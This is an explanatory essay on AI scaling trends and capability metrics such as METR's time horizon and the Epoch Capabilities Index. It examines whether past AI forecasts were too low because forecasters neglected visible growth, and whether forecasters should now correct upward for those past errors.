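# Can well-known AI scaling trends still surprise the forecasters who extrapolate them?

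## The trends and how forecasts are drawn from them

An AI scaling trend is roughly steady growth, over years, in an input to AI systems (computing power, money, better methods) or in a measure of what the systems can do. Forecasts of AI progress from before about 2024 were often too low, and one suspected reason is that forecasters left this growth out. Charts of the trends are now public and anyone can extend them, so the question is whether AI progress can still surprise people who do.

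### What grows

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. Training compute for the most advanced models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Much of that growth comes from investment. Companies spend more on chips and data centres, and each dollar buys more calculation as chips improve.

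Algorithmic efficiency rises when a given capability takes less compute to reach. If a training run needed 100 units of compute last year to reach some score, and better methods or data now reach the same score with 50, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is the amount of compute used multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. It is roughly the compute that the methods of that date would have needed to do equally well.

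Because the factors multiply, modest growth in each produces large growth overall. Suppose that in one year a company doubles its spending, chips deliver 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result. Compute triples, and effective compute grows sixfold. After three such years, effective compute has grown 216-fold. A forecaster who counted spending and chips but not methods would expect 27-fold growth, and one who counted only spending would expect eightfold.

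Dollars and chips can be counted. Efficiency has to be inferred, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out one way of doing it. They relate a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with each proportional increase in compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The same equation can be written *C* = *k* log(*F* × e^(*b*/*k*)), where the quantity in brackets is effective compute, apart from a constant factor that depends on the reference date. To find *k*, the researchers compared larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's openly available Llama models, since models in a family share a training recipe. They then estimated how fast *b* had risen among leading models. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold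 a year, but results from the three families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. The researchers also assumed that the efficiency gain is the same for small and large training runs, which they could not test with the available data.

### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its pace is usually stated as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year, which is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and 8 for four months. After three years, it has grown about 35-fold at the first pace and 512-fold at the second.

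On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then nearly vertical. Forecasters usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Steady exponential growth then becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and forecasters extrapolate by extending the line. When several sources of growth multiply together, their slopes add. In the invented example, spending contributes one doubling a year, chips 0.58 and methods another one, which makes 2.58 doublings a year, or one every 4.6 months. However, a point that sits only slightly off the line on this scale may be off by a factor of two.

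### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Its time horizon metric measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four file names is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on average on most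 of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, with automatic scoring. To the pattern of successes and failures the researchers fitted a curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

The variable *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when *x* is zero. Here *x* is zero when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is calculated from the same curve and is four to six times shorter.

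The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from early 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The two end points alone would give a little over six months, because o3 sits above the line. After METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time was 196 days for the whole period and 131 days for models released since 2023.

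Time horizons are easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works on its own for two hours. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long capable newcomers take, and people who know the work can be much faster. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Horizons differ even more between kinds of task. METR (2026) estimates that horizons for operating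 a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

The slope of the trend line is more reliable than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the models' horizons together. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks affects the slope more. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, and METR attributes the change mainly to the tasks.

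Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart.

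METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision adds tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

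### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure starts from benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI models get a percentage score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because it can't separate models that all score about 0% or all score about 100%, and new models pass through the range in between within a year or two. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

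Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, suppose that each model has one capability number *C* and each benchmark one difficulty number *D*:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope α determines how fast scores climb around that point. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that together best reproduce all the known scores, which in the original paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method relies on overlap between the tests that different models took. If an old model and a newer one both took an easy test, and the newer one also took a hard test, the old model can be compared with models that took only the hard one. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so a steady rise in capability over time comes from the scores themselves.

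The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version that Epoch AI keeps up to date. It currently uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding ten to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful.

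An example from Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how a gain in ECI affects benchmark scores. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same rate of progress in ECI will look slow on WeirdML and fast on ARC-AGI.

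A steady ECI trend is a straight line on a chart with an ordinary, non-logarithmic scale. This fits the efficiency equation given earlier, in which capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute multiplies by the same factor every year, capability gains the same number of points every year. The straight line also fits METR's chart, because five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. That ratio is an observed one and could change.

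The index shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune models to particular tests, and a single score hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues, for example, found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Forecasters also have to deal with changes to past scores. Epoch AI refits all the results jointly whenever it adds new ones, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI may also revisit the two anchor points.

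### Who forecasts, and what a forecast states

Epoch AI publishes trends in compute, spending and efficiency as well as the ECI, and METR publishes the time horizon. Forecasters, who may work with or without these trends, fall into a few groups. Domain experts, mostly AI researchers, answer surveys that ask for probabilities or dates. Organisers select superforecasters from any field for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Online forecasters enter predictions on sites such as Metaculus, which pools them, or trade on prediction markets such as Manifold. Modellers write their assumptions as equations. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, for instance, projected when enough compute would be available to match estimates of what the human brain uses, and Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

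They can all be compared with mechanical extrapolation, the forecast that a fixed rule gives without human judgment. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings. At seven months each, that is just under four years, so counting from April 2025, when METR added o3 to its chart, gives early 2029. Kwa and colleagues extended their fitted line and got a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

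Forecasters usually give a range too, as percentiles. If a forecaster's 20th percentile for some quantity is 15, she sees a 20% chance that the true value will be 15 or less. Her median is her 50th percentile, the value she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. A group's median forecast, by contrast, is the middle one when the members' forecasts are sorted. It can look precise even when the members disagree widely.

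*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a trend line can be turned into percentiles. When Cotra, who has since joined METR, made her forecast in January 2026, the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, and the doubling time since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40, which leaves a 40% chance of a result outside that range. The range is nearly even around the median on a logarithmic scale, since each step is a factor of about 1.6. Over twelve months, the 20th percentile, median and 80th percentile correspond to doubling times of roughly seven and a half, five and four months.

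## Continued growth and continued neglect are separate claims

A common argument for expecting more surprises depends on two claims but doesn't separate them. *Continued growth* is the claim that compute, investment and algorithmic efficiency will keep growing at roughly their recent rates. *Continued neglect* is the claim that forecasters will keep leaving out, wholly or partly, growth that is already visible in the data when they forecast. The argument is that past forecasts were too low because they left out this growth, and that the next ones will be too low as well because the growth is continuing.

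Either claim can be true without the other, and each needs different evidence. Chip orders and company budgets are evidence about growth, while evidence of neglect has to come from the forecasts and the reasons people gave for them. Fast growth surprises people only when it differs from what they expected.

### The four combinations

Suppose an input to AI has been growing fourfold a year, and two people forecast it two years ahead. One assumes that it will only double each year, which neglects half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, since fourfold growth is two doublings. The other assumes fourfold growth. The input then either keeps growing fourfold a year or slows to threefold.

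| | Neglect continues (forecast: 4-fold in two years) | Neglect ends (forecast: 16-fold in two years) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues (result: 16-fold) | Too low by a factor of 4 | No error |
| Growth slows (result: 9-fold) | Too low by a factor of 2.25 | Too high by a factor of 1.8 |

The neglectful forecaster predicts too little progress if growth continues. If growth slows, the slowdown counteracts her mistake. Her forecast is still too low if the input grows threefold a year, exactly right if it grows twofold, and too high if it grows more slowly than that. An exactly right forecast would be due to luck and wouldn't be evidence that her method works.

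A forecaster who includes all the visible growth overpredicts when growth slows, and can keep doing so for years. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry describe how this happened to the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, it kept forecasting productivity growth at the pre-2008 rate long after that growth had stopped. On a chart, its successive five-year forecasts all point up and away from the results.

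The remaining case is steady growth that everyone already expects. Progress is as fast as it was when people neglected the growth, but forecasters are not surprised on average. Forecasters can anticipate steep trends in other technologies, such as solar power. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. They used the records of 53 technologies to work out how far such trends tend to stray. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, so flat prices would have surprised anyone who accepted their forecast.

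A forecaster who expects no surprise on average can still be surprised by individual results. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, by Nesov, Ruby and colleagues, sets out the reasoning, which comes from probability theory. If she expects the next result to beat her forecast, she should raise the forecast now, until the surprises she expects in each direction balance. Those surprises need not be equally likely. For example, she may see an 80% chance of a result a quarter of a doubling below her forecast and a 20% chance of one a full doubling above it. Since 0.8 × 0.25 equals 0.2 × 1, she expects no surprise on average, although she is sure to be wrong. The principle covers only her own expectations, so someone who knows that she leaves growth out can still predict which way she will err.

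### The parts of a forecast error

Forecast errors, like growth rates, add up on a logarithmic scale. With logarithms to base 2, one unit of error is one doubling. Let *g* be the rate, in doublings a year, at which a quantity was really growing when someone made a forecast. Let *a* be the rate the forecaster assumed, and *T* the number of years ahead. Then:

log₂(result) − log₂(forecast) = (*g* − *a*) × *T* + trend break + mismatch + noise

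The total is positive when the forecaster underpredicts and negative when she overpredicts. The formula assumes that she knows the current level. An out-of-date starting figure adds a separate error that is the same however far ahead she forecasts.

A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate. It contributes the change in the rate multiplied by the number of years the change is in effect during the forecast. If growth drops from 2 doublings a year to 1.5 halfway through a two-year forecast, the contribution is −0.5 doublings. Mismatch arises when a forecaster extrapolates one quantity to predict another, such as training compute to predict company revenue, and the two don't move together. Noise covers accidents of timing and measurement, such as a model released a month after the forecast's end date.

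Farmer and Lafond model forecast error as coming only from noise and from error in the estimated growth rate, leaving out trend breaks. Some breaks did occur in their data and added to the errors they measured, but they judge that such breaks are not so large or common as to make forecasting impossible. In their model, each year's noise carries over into the next, so both sources of error grow as the forecast extends further ahead. The rate error grows faster, so a small mistake about the rate can go unnoticed in short forecasts and still make long ones badly wrong. If a forecaster estimates the growth rate from five yearly changes, the rate error contributes a fifth as much as noise to the expected squared error one year ahead, an equal amount five years ahead, and twice as much ten years ahead.

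There are two ways to get the rate wrong, and only one of them is neglect. Let *v* be the rate visible in the data when the forecaster made her forecast. Then:

*g* − *a* = (*v* − *a*) + (*g* − *v*)

The difference *v* − *a* is neglect, visible growth that the forecaster left out. The difference *g* − *v* is honest misestimation, which arises because the data available at the time misrepresented the true rate. Suppose a quantity was growing by 2 doublings a year, the data showed 1.8, and the forecaster assumed 1. After two years her forecast is 2 doublings too low, with 1.6 due to neglect and 0.4 to misestimation.

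Neglecting growth always makes a forecast too low, whereas misestimating its rate can make the forecast too high or too low. Neglect is also easy to fix, since the forecaster only has to look at the chart, while a better estimate of the rate may take years of new data. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report and Tom Davidson's 2023 model are examples of misestimation. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, both included growth in effective compute, but data from 2020 to 2025 showed that they had set its rate too low.

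The data often support several values of *v*. For example, METR's January estimates of the time horizon's doubling time amount to about 1.9 doublings a year over the whole period and 2.8 for models since 2023. Two forecasters who used different figures would disagree by a factor of 3.6 after two years. Neither would be showing neglect, but a forecaster who assumed one doubling a year with no reason to expect a slowdown would be.

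Comparing human forecasts with mechanical extrapolation is one way to measure neglect. Extrapolation uses the visible trend's rate, *v*, so on the logarithmic scale its forecast exceeds the human one by (*v* − *a*) × *T*. That difference does not depend on later events, so one can check for neglect on the day people forecast, as long as one also knows whether they had grounds for expecting growth to slow. The size of the eventual miss is weaker evidence, because a trend break or a mismatch can produce the same miss.

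### Counting the same growth twice

Forecasters who have tended to predict too low may want to raise their next forecast to compensate. Whether they should do so depends on what that forecast already includes.

The input in the earlier example grows fourfold a year, so it grew 16-fold over two years. A group of forecasters had assumed that it would double each year, so they forecast fourfold growth over the two years, which was too low by a factor of four. The group is now forecasting the next two years, in which the input will again grow 16-fold, and one member proposes multiplying the new forecast by four to correct for the last error. The table shows what happens under three assumptions about yearly growth.

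| Assumed growth per year | Two-year forecast | Error | Forecast × 4 | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1-fold | 4 doublings too low | 4-fold | 2 doublings too low |
| Twofold | 4-fold | 2 doublings too low | 16-fold | None |
| Fourfold | 16-fold | None | 64-fold | 2 doublings too high |

The correction works if the group still assumes twofold growth a year, because it adds the missing annual doubling. If the group has already switched to fourfold growth, the correction counts that doubling twice. The resulting forecast is 64-fold growth in two years, or eightfold a year, a rate that appears nowhere in the data. A group that has moved to threefold growth needs only a partial correction. It forecasts 9-fold growth over two years and needs to multiply that by about 1.8. Multiplying by four would give 36-fold, more than twice the true result.

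A past error therefore justifies a correction only to the extent that the forecaster's present method would still make it. Forecasters can check this by applying their present method to the data available at an earlier date and comparing the forecast with what happened, which Farmer and Lafond call hindcasting. If a method that extends the visible trend would also have given forecasts that were too low, neglect of the trend does not fully explain the old errors.

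Economists have long adjusted forecasts by past errors, which is called intercept correction. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a paper on why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021, adjusts a model's forecasts by the error that the same kind of model made in 1978–79. The adjustment helps if the old error is a good guide to the new one. In the simulations of *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), correcting for the previous error improved forecasts when errors were strongly persistent. For a single forecast with no constant bias, offsetting the whole of the last error reduces the expected squared error only if the correlation between successive errors is above 0.5, and offsetting half of it requires a correlation above 0.25. If a forecaster has just replaced a method that neglected growth, her last error is no longer a good guide to her next one.

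Castle and Hendry's remedy for the productivity forecasts also replaces the old trend rate with one re-estimated from very recent data. This cut the typical error from 3.63 to 1.21.

Forecasters can also count one surprise several times. If a single new model beats the forecasts on five benchmarks, the forecaster has learned mostly one thing, and five upward revisions would be too many. A comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, an essay about forecasters who keep revising in the same direction, makes a similar point. A long run of revisions in one direction may reveal a bias, but the bias may be reacting repeatedly to evidence that is not independent.

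Past misses can still matter to a forecaster who has fixed her growth rate, because they may show that her ranges were too narrow. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Eli Lifland reviewed his own record and found that results on Metaculus, across all subjects, fell in the extreme tails of his predictions too often. Widening the range corrects this and doesn't require raising the median.

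### The argument against an upward correction

Javier Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (July 2023) found that participants in a forecasting contest had underpredicted progress on benchmarks, though not progress in general. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, asked him whether the bias would persist. Prieto replied on 2 August that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but that this need not continue, because forecasters may have learned from the experience or AI progress might slow down. He said he wouldn't bet on a slowdown, but he expected that forecasters had already learned to some extent, as he had himself.

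His two reasons correspond to the end of neglect and the end of growth. If forecasters learn to stop neglecting growth, the bias disappears as long as growth continues, but they overpredict if it then slows. Six days later, Mühlbacher announced a Metaculus question on whether the underestimation would continue, and mentioned overreaction to Prieto's post as one way forecasters might come to overestimate.

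A commenter on Lifland's retrospective argued that because progress had beaten all the forecasts, people should also expect human-level AI sooner than they had thought. Lifland answered that a few data points didn't justify a strong update, and cited an earlier analysis that had found weak signs of error in the other direction. A larger record would meet his objection, but the commenter's inference would still work only for a date based on the old growth rates. Bringing forward a date that already includes the new rates would count the faster progress twice.

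Spelled out, the case against an upward correction has three premises:

1. Neglect of visible growth caused much of the past underprediction.
2. Forecasters no longer neglect that growth.
3. No other source of error makes forecasts too low on average.

The argument concludes that a forecast extending the current trend needs no upward correction for past underprediction. Strictly, this follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. The premise about the past is meant to explain why earlier forecasts were too low. If neglect did not cause those errors, something else did, and it may still affect forecasts.

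Hindcasts could refute the claim that neglect was the main reason past forecasts were too low. They would do so if mechanical extrapolation from the data available at the time gave forecasts as low as the human ones. *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry, 2000) found that in economics, shifts in the underlying averages and trends are a major cause of systematic forecast failure, and that other sources seem to pose fewer problems. AI forecasts may similarly have been too low because growth sped up while forecasters kept to a rate that had been right before.

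Refuting the claim that neglect has ended would require current forecasts that fall below the visible trend with no stated reason for expecting a slowdown. Some forecasters still leave trends out. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, participants' stated reasons suggest that failure to extrapolate helped make the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, 20 points too low, although most of the other benchmark medians were close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. That is weaker evidence of neglect, since people also revise upward when they learn something that nobody could have seen before. Forecasters also don't always learn from experience. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US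 nuclear power costs that stayed too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Neglect may also persist in some groups and not others, in which case a survey of people who have never seen the charts would need correcting, but a forecast that starts from the charts would not.

The claim that nothing else pushes forecasts too low is the hardest to establish because it covers every other term in the error formula. Repeated acceleration or a lasting mismatch would refute it. If an input grew twofold a year, then fourfold, then eightfold, a forecaster who always extended the latest rate would be too low by one doubling a year each time, and she could improve her next forecast by correcting for her last error. As for a mismatch, Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks that AI can't yet perform, so forecasters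 who only extrapolate will greatly underestimate its pace and impact. Slowdowns make forecasts too high, and if they are the larger risk, the trend forecast should be corrected downward.

Even where something else does make forecasts too low, forecasters should correct for that specific cause, and the size of their past errors is a poor guide to the correction. For example, if extrapolation misses the economic value of new abilities, they should raise their revenue forecasts but leave their training compute forecasts unchanged.

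## Whether past forecasts were too low because they left growth out

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked leading AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and 352 answered. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with events up to 2023 and found no bias in either direction, with six dates too early and six too late. The only result outside the respondents' 90% range was that no AI had yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

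Respondents who ignored growth in compute and improvements in methods should have predicted most milestones too late. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* tested whether shifting all the dates would have helped. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the milestone arrived and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected everything later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 if sooner by the same factor. If they had neglected growth across the board, the sooner dates should have improved their score.

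Both analyses depend on debatable grading. For example, Alexander judged that AI could write a good high-school history essay by 2023, but the other analysis lists this as not achieved by then. The results are also evenly balanced only overall, and they differ by field. In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper point out that AI advanced more slowly than the experts expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

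A check in 2023 could also test only the forecasts with nearer dates. The median respondent in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and AI systems did so about 40 years early. Assuming the wrong growth rate could produce an error that large, but many respondents probably had no growth rate in mind. When Grace asked in two ways when machines would do all human work better and more cheaply, the median answers were 2061 and 2138.

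Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording. By 2023, nine milestones had come sooner than the median date. None could have come later yet, because the earliest median date in the new answers was 2024, so the count is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. The stronger evidence is that eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range. Some had even happened before the survey went out. An AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent expected this in 2027. In those cases, respondents were wrong about what AI could already do, which is a different mistake from leaving out growth. They also expected to wait between four and ten years for five milestones that ChatGPT reached within three months.

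Alexander suspects that people name a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. The typical predicted date moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Answers chosen because they sound reasonable leave out growth because they involve no calculation at all.

### Contests on AI benchmarks

Contests with prizes give a better record, because participants state full probability ranges and have a reason to think about them. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto looked up where each true result fell among the percentiles of the crowd's forecast. If the forecasts were not biased high or low, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and they were when all the questions were taken together. The crowd's forecasts were too low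 for benchmarks, but this was balanced by forecasts that were too high for compute and the number of research papers. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but that could be chance. A smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020 showed no bias, although its 34 answers were too few to divide by subject.

The compute result is weak evidence against the neglect explanation. A crowd that underpredicted benchmarks because it ignored the growth of compute should have underpredicted compute too. But the compute questions covered measures such as the price of calculation on graphics chips and the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had also pushed chip prices up.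 The questions were therefore a poor guide to what people expected AI companies to spend on training.

The best-known misses come from contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 and reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. These were the first results:

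| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from high-school mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images despite tampering) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The last benchmark, which measures robustness, came in below the forecast.

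For MMLU, a rough extrapolation from earlier scores suggests that the human forecast was too low because it left growth out. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, released in February 2019, and 48.9% for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model from October 2020. A straight line through those two points reaches about 66% in June 2022, close to the actual result and nine points above the human forecast. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and lines from GPT-2 to GPT-3 end anywhere from 59% to 83%, depending on which GPT-3 score one uses, but all of them end above the forecast.

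MATH is different because there was no upward trend to extend when the benchmark appeared in early 2021. The best score then was 6.9%. Its creators had found that bigger models did only slightly better, and Planned Obsolescence quotes their warning that substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecaster who extrapolated from these results would have predicted about as little progress as the Hypermind forecasters did, or less.

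The jump to 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model. Steinhardt traced it to several changes. Google trained Minerva on mathematical text that earlier collections of web pages had often filtered out, and had it write out its reasoning step by step. Google also had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 points. Size mattered less, as the largest version, nearly nine times as big as the next, scored only 7 points higher. Forecasters knew that methods improve, but they couldn't have predicted from an average rate of improvement that these changes would suit this test so well.

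Percentages make the error look larger than it was. On the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, the forecast rise from 6.9% to 12.7% takes about a quarter of the capability gain needed for the actual rise to 50.3%. That is still a large error. The error was also partly luck, because Google published the result on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

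Steinhardt also considered whether the forecasters were just bad at forecasting. The prizes came to about $80 per person per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. The group gave a score of at least 50% only about a one-in-four chance, even by 2026.

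### What extrapolation would have given a year later

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. He also worked out what would happen if recent progress continued without slowing, so his forecasts can be compared directly with mechanical extrapolation.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend with no slowdown | 85% | 82% or 89% |
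| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The lower MMLU extrapolation starts from the best score on record, and the higher one starts from 74.2%, the score he calculated for a model that combined the strengths of two existing ones. The median Hypermind forecast was below 74.2%, although there was still a year left for progress. The forecasters left growth out, since they expected a lower score than existing methods could probably already achieve.

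Extending the trend line on MATH would have given a forecast 15 points too high. Steinhardt did better by assuming that progress would slow to about 60% of its earlier pace, because scores on a new benchmark often leap at first and then rise more slowly. Someone who knew that pattern in 2021 might also have considered a leap on MATH more likely. For example, scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The first forecasters could have used this evidence, but it came from the history of benchmarks, and a chart of training compute wouldn't have shown it.

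In his MATH forecast, Steinhardt listed larger models as a source of improvement but forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data as well. When he reviewed the forecast in 2023, he attributed about 2 of the 18 points that MATH scores had gained to this additional data. He attributed another 9 to a larger model and a better balance between its size and its training data, and 8 to training the model on step-by-step solutions. Having less mathematical training text probably lowered the model's score by a point. Despite the omission, his forecast was slightly too high.

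### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made predictions, tried to persuade one another, and could then revise their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Participants had given low probabilities to what AI later achieved.

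| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave the four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. Timing may explain some of the gap between the groups, because Minerva appeared close to the deadline for the first round of forecasts. Steinhardt found that the superforecasters' first-round 95th-percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was just 55%, and suggested that the experts may have heard about Minerva in time.

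Individual participants in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, but the comparison covers all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Participants also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. That rule would have done terribly on MATH, and its good overall result reflects how many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The overall ranking therefore doesn't show whether the trend rule would have beaten people on AI, so it is little evidence that they left growth out. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

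The same people expected too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so they were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, with superforecasters predicting $4.50 a kilogram and experts $3.50, against an actual $7.50. People who generally refuse to believe in fast growth would not make these mistakes, so whatever held down the two groups' AI forecasts was more specific to AI.

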